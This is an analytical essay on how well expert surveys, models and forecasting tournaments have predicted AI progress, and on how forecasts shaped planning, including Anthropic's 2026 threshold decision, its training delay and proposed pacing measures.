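Katja Grace's team asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 responses from researchers at the same two conferences. According to Alexander, only about 45 of these researchers had taken part in 2016, so the comparison mostly shows what two similar groups thought six years apart.

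The median date moved three years later, and 12 of the 32 dates moved later by five years or more. The median shift was halfway between the zero years expected if the experts had been tracking real progress and nothing had surprised them, and the six years expected if they had been predicting the same number of years ahead out of habit.

The 2022 group's forecasts were much less accurate than the 2016 group's. AI achieved nine of the tasks, all before their new 50% dates. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. They expected AI to play championship poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019.

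The poker answer is not entirely fair evidence, because respondents may have assumed that no task on the list had already been solved. ChatGPT is a better test. It came out three months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's account, met five further milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away.

The 2022 experts also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. They expected AI to solve Angry Birds first, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI solved the tasks.

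Habit does not explain why three dates moved much earlier between 2016 and 2022: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and a bestselling novel by 14. Both mathematics dates moved in the right direction, and the new Putnam date of 2027 was nearly correct. The novel's date had already moved much earlier in a 2019 survey. Horowitz reports that its 50% date moved from 2059 to 2034 when the 2016 and 2019 surveys were analysed in the same way, possibly because language models had improved.

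The experts seem to have noticed large changes in the fields that got the most attention and given a familiar number of years for the rest. Many may not have known how far work outside their own speciality had advanced. If so, a survey of thousands of researchers is a poor way to find out what AI can already do, and an even worse way to predict what it will do next.

A third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. It came almost a year after ChatGPT. Forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks were earlier than in 2022, but the average change was only one year. Grace and colleagues also compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with the published 2016 figures, and 15 were still later.

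AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, are "coming soon". They would show whether the experts kept moving their dates earlier or went back to putting them about as many years ahead as before.

### How the HLMI dates moved

The forecast dates for HLMI followed a different pattern from those for the narrow tasks. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, HLMI meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. All three surveys also included a question about full automation of labour.

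| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Had it stayed at 45 years, the forecast dates would have been 2067 and 2068. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, far more than the average change for the narrow tasks.

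It is hard to say whether this shift reflected better judgement or a reaction to the news. The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT, but forecasts for the narrow tasks had moved much less on average. The wording of the question also still mattered greatly. In 2023, respondents asked to name years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put it 34 years away.

The 2019 survey asked some of the original respondents again, which avoids comparing different people. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076 in little more than three years. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060, using a somewhat easier definition. Horowitz notes that the change among the 49 was not statistically significant. Even so, the results give no sign that individual researchers were steadily refining their estimates before the language-model boom.

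### HLMI and transformative AI forecasts that are still open

Few of the pre-2018 forecasts of HLMI can be marked right or wrong yet. One exception is from October 2015, when Muehlhauser confidently and correctly predicted that a machine able to do 95% of occupations as well as the median worker would not arrive within ten years. Sutskever's July 2017 plan, under which AGI might have arrived between 2023 and 2025, can't be scored because it gave the earliest plausible date and no probability.

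The most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, and respondents to the 2016 survey gave it a 10% chance by 2025 under a stricter definition. HLMI had not arrived by either date, which is consistent with both forecasts but is very weak evidence of the forecasters' skill.

On its own, the lack of HLMI before 2025 should have made the 2016 group expect it slightly later. They had given it a 10% chance of arriving before 2025 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2061. Ruling out the first 10% lowers the chance of HLMI by 2061 from 50% to 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%. Respondents to the 2023 survey instead expected HLMI earlier, so they must have thought that recent progress outweighed the years that had passed without it.

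Karnofsky's claim of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 has almost ten years left, and neither outcome will refute it. The arrival of general AI by 2036 would, however, be strong evidence against the National Science and Technology Council's judgement that this was "very unlikely".

The 2016 survey's definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task, so slow progress in robotics could delay it for many years after AI has overtaken people in mathematics. Karnofsky's definition can be met more easily, by AI that can do all of scientists' work on a single world-changing technology. Mathematics is closer to that work than folding laundry is, although much of science also involves laboratories and equipment.

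Current forecasts put HLMI much sooner than the 2016 survey did, but they are also unproven, so they can't be used to judge the survey's accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Many were junior AI professionals worried about the technology's dangers, so the group probably leaned towards early dates. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests of AI research and development.

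In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so most of the increase that both groups expected by December had already happened.

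## Whether more forecasting has changed planning since 2018

If a shortage of forecasts held planners back in 2016, their plans should have changed after 2018, when forecasts became more common. Researchers repeated the big expert survey, built models and ran forecasting tournaments, and by 2026 one group was revising its forecast dates every few months. A decision that a planner would have made differently if the forecast date had been decades later is better evidence of influence than a citation, since planners can cite a forecast without changing their plans.

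### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

After relying on a forecast in 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how much to trust such forecasts. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies that graded large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found a few and commissioned another, but learned little from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but people disagree about where a city ends, and the graders had no figures for that exact year.

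Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. A forecaster could also get a good record by predicting only easy things, such as a world population above 5 billion in ten years. To detect this, a grader must compare the forecasts with those of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions, but few studies make that comparison possible.

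The most careful evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most forecasts in his later project looked only one to six months ahead. His earlier project included questions up to 25 years ahead, but in the results he published in 2005, the forecasts he called long-term mostly covered three to five years. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) wrote that even superforecasters do no better than a coin toss more than five years out. Muehlhauser had heard similar claims and had assumed a larger drop in accuracy than Tetlock measured.

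Officials therefore had little evidence either for trusting long-range forecasts or for dismissing them as no better than chance.

Open Philanthropy responded by continuing to make its own forecasts. Staff included them in grant write-ups, and many had several hours of training in stating probabilities. The funder also supported Tetlock's research. This is a small, documented change in how a funder works. Forecasting was a minor part of staff members' jobs, and they wrote the forecasts quickly, often too vaguely to be scored later.

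Other researchers wanted forecasts that were easier to plan with. Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, included measuring and forecasting AI progress in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which set out questions for other researchers. Gruetzemacher thought forecasts consisting only of dates were undesirable. He proposed that experts combine many kinds of forecast into a map of which technologies might lead to which, with probabilities for when each might arrive. An organisation would use the map in its strategic planning, and the results would shape the next round of forecasts.

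### Cotra's estimate from biological comparisons

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced the most detailed model of the period in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The hardware forecasts of 2015 had asked when computers could run something like a brain. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative system, which takes far more computing. Her model has four main steps:

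1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra spread her probabilities over several biological comparisons. One was the computation a person's brain does while growing up, and the most demanding was all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.
2. Reduce that number each year as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
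3. Estimate how many operations a dollar will buy each year.
4. Estimate the most that a developer would spend on one training run.

Training is affordable in a given year if:

operations needed ÷ gain from better algorithms ≤ dollars spent × operations per dollar

The model's probability for a given year is the share of Cotra's probability distribution that meets this condition. The estimates in the first step vary widely. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, while the estimate based on evolution is many orders of magnitude larger.

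Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra used these figures as a rough guide to when transformative AI would arrive. She expected them to be too high for the next few years, because data or testing might hold developers up, and too low for the distant future, because researchers might find a different route. Her own 50% date was 2050, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

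Cotra worked for a funder, Open Philanthropy, so her model could reach decision-makers more directly than most. But Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority four years earlier, and her results gave it no reason to reverse that, though a date 50 years later might have. Other forecasters used the model more visibly. When a team replaced some of Cotra's estimates with superforecasters' estimates, the 50% date moved to about 2080. The team left her biological comparisons unchanged, so disagreement about the other inputs alone moved the date by decades.

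### Tournaments and conflicting probabilities

Those estimates came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other subjects. They put in much more effort than most survey respondents had, working in teams and writing out their reasoning, and they could win prizes for good arguments.

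The table compares some of the probabilities that Hadshar collected. The events differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Training a transformative system is affordable | 8% | 46% |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 21% |
| Tournament AI experts, October 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 9% | 46% |
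| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, January 2023 | AI can pass a very demanding Turing test | 31% | 63% |

By early 2023, superforecasters in a tournament had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, and the forecasting group Samotsvety had put it at 31%. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the gap, and only five AI experts answered the tournament question. Still, a ministry could now find a forecast to cite whether it wanted to act or do nothing.

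Some of the tournament's participants also contradicted themselves, even after months of discussion. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. AI experts gave 15% and 5%. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2070.

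Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate on technical questions than on the consequences planners care about. Epoch AI graded 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the figure reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high". It did, and a health ministry would have cared much more about that error than about the mathematics score.

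### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games and expert feedback. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They included many specific predictions so they could check their progress.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on a software test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The group averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing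 power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%. The forecasters graded their own predictions but published each prediction and result for others to check.

At 65% of the pace, the scenario's final year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasts then changed direction:

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's 50% date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.
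- In August the dates barely changed, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, felt somewhat more confident in them.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they meant AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

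The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. That speed-up came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, then less than three months old, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

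A funder who used the February grading to plan a three-year programme would have learned nine months later that the same forecasters expected automated AI research less than two years into the programme. Forecasters are being honest when they revise their forecasts often, but plans that take years to carry out can't change as often.

The new dates most clearly affected the advice of the group itself, which now called a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent. It is much harder to show that the scenario influenced any government's decision, because officials rarely disclose which forecast persuaded them. The November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If officials did slow AI development because of them, the dates would probably turn out too early, so a forecast that changes policy can be harder to grade than one that has no effect.

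### Anthropic's threshold

A clearer case of a forecast affecting an official decision came from Anthropic in November 2026. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The threshold also applies if the company expects this doubling but it has not happened yet.

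*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models. A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it, so a company that waits for the results may make its safety decisions too late. Anthropic had already admitted in a 2 November version of the filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

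Observation alone would not have settled the question. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate of about two ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

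Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Readers of Karnofsky's 2016 forecast similarly could not see the list of research problems it depended on.

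It is also unclear how much difference the decision made. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for insider threats, test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports for outside review. In the filing, it said only that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so its statement is not the kind of long-range forecast that planners lacked in 2016.

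### What a six-week training delay would achieve

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei had been one of Karnofsky's three technical advisers on the 2016 forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he has worked on AI's risks since 2016 and argues that the size of those risks depends on people's choices.

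The delay was at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers anyone stealing the model would need. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He did not mention the threshold in that passage or give a date for any capability.

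In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published a day later, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company loses much less than six weeks of progress because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay's effect.

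Amodei had also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors, and Anthropic was trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimated the effect of limiting the computing power that companies could use to make AI more capable.

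| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
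| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid, AI-driven progress | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's team and Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their agreement is not independent support. METR's estimate a few weeks earlier had also been far from what the model predicted. The model may still be better at comparing measures than at predicting dates, because some errors would affect every row in the same direction. But if it is wrong about how strongly AI speeds up research, the estimated delays could be far off.

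The figure of two to three days also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to improve security before training a particular model. Anthropic gained at least six weeks for that work, regardless of how the delay affected when dangerous capabilities arrived in general.

Lifland's estimate came too late to influence Anthropic's decision to delay. It could still help legislators who were considering Amodei's proposal, by showing that a wait before each new model might gain months while one late training run might gain days. Forecasters in 2016 gave planners a date and left them to work out how to respond, whereas these estimates describe what a particular measure might achieve.

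### Would better forecasts have changed policy in 2016?

The best evidence that more forecasts would have changed planning comes from organisations that acted on forecasts at the time. Open Philanthropy gave AI risk a higher priority because it saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and Sutskever used his private plan for AGI to argue for thousands more chips at OpenAI. A few people could make these decisions quickly, without persuading a legislature.

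An early warning could also have prompted a lot of work that takes years. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, which they said the world still lacked. Sutskever added that people had to build them "before we need them". A government that in 2016 took seriously even a 10% chance of needing these tools by 2026 could have spent ten years working on them.

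The White House is the hardest case for this argument because its officials already had Müller and Bostrom's survey and still set long-term concerns aside. Another survey with similar dates would probably not have changed that. Officials needed a reason to believe the dates, and three years later Muehlhauser still could not find a good record of accuracy for forecasts that far ahead.

More effort might not have produced an earlier date either. In 2022 superforecasters had six more years of evidence than anyone had in 2016, four months to work and a reason to be accurate, and they gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. A similar tournament in 2016 might well have reassured the White House. Better forecasts would have changed policy only if somebody could have made them and officials would have believed them, and there is little evidence for either.

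### The case for monitoring and fast response

The alternative is to take measures that help on most timelines, watch closely what AI can do, and be ready to react. The White House recommended part of this in 2016, when it asked officials to track milestones. Supporters can point to an acceleration that was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. METR learned of it in November 2026 through access to Anthropic's internal data, and the forecasters learned of it from people who had measured it.

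OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule of this kind. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not go past them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would apply whenever models reached them, so nobody would need to predict the year. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought this would help but preferred other measures, partly because a company could manipulate the score. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses advances made after the first stage of training.

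The events of 2026 also show that monitoring can leave little time to respond. Anthropic noticed one acceleration only afterwards, and METR could not publish much of what it found. By the time the measurements were clear enough to alarm the forecasters, they expected fully automated AI research within about a year. If their model is right, a quick response such as a six-week training delay would gain only days.

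Fast response also depends on tools built in advance. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted those tools partly because nobody can predict exactly how much automated research will speed up progress, which is a reason to be ready on any timeline. But being ready costs money for years before anything happens. To justify that spending in 2016, an official would have needed to believe that an early arrival was likely enough to be worth paying for, even without knowing the right year.
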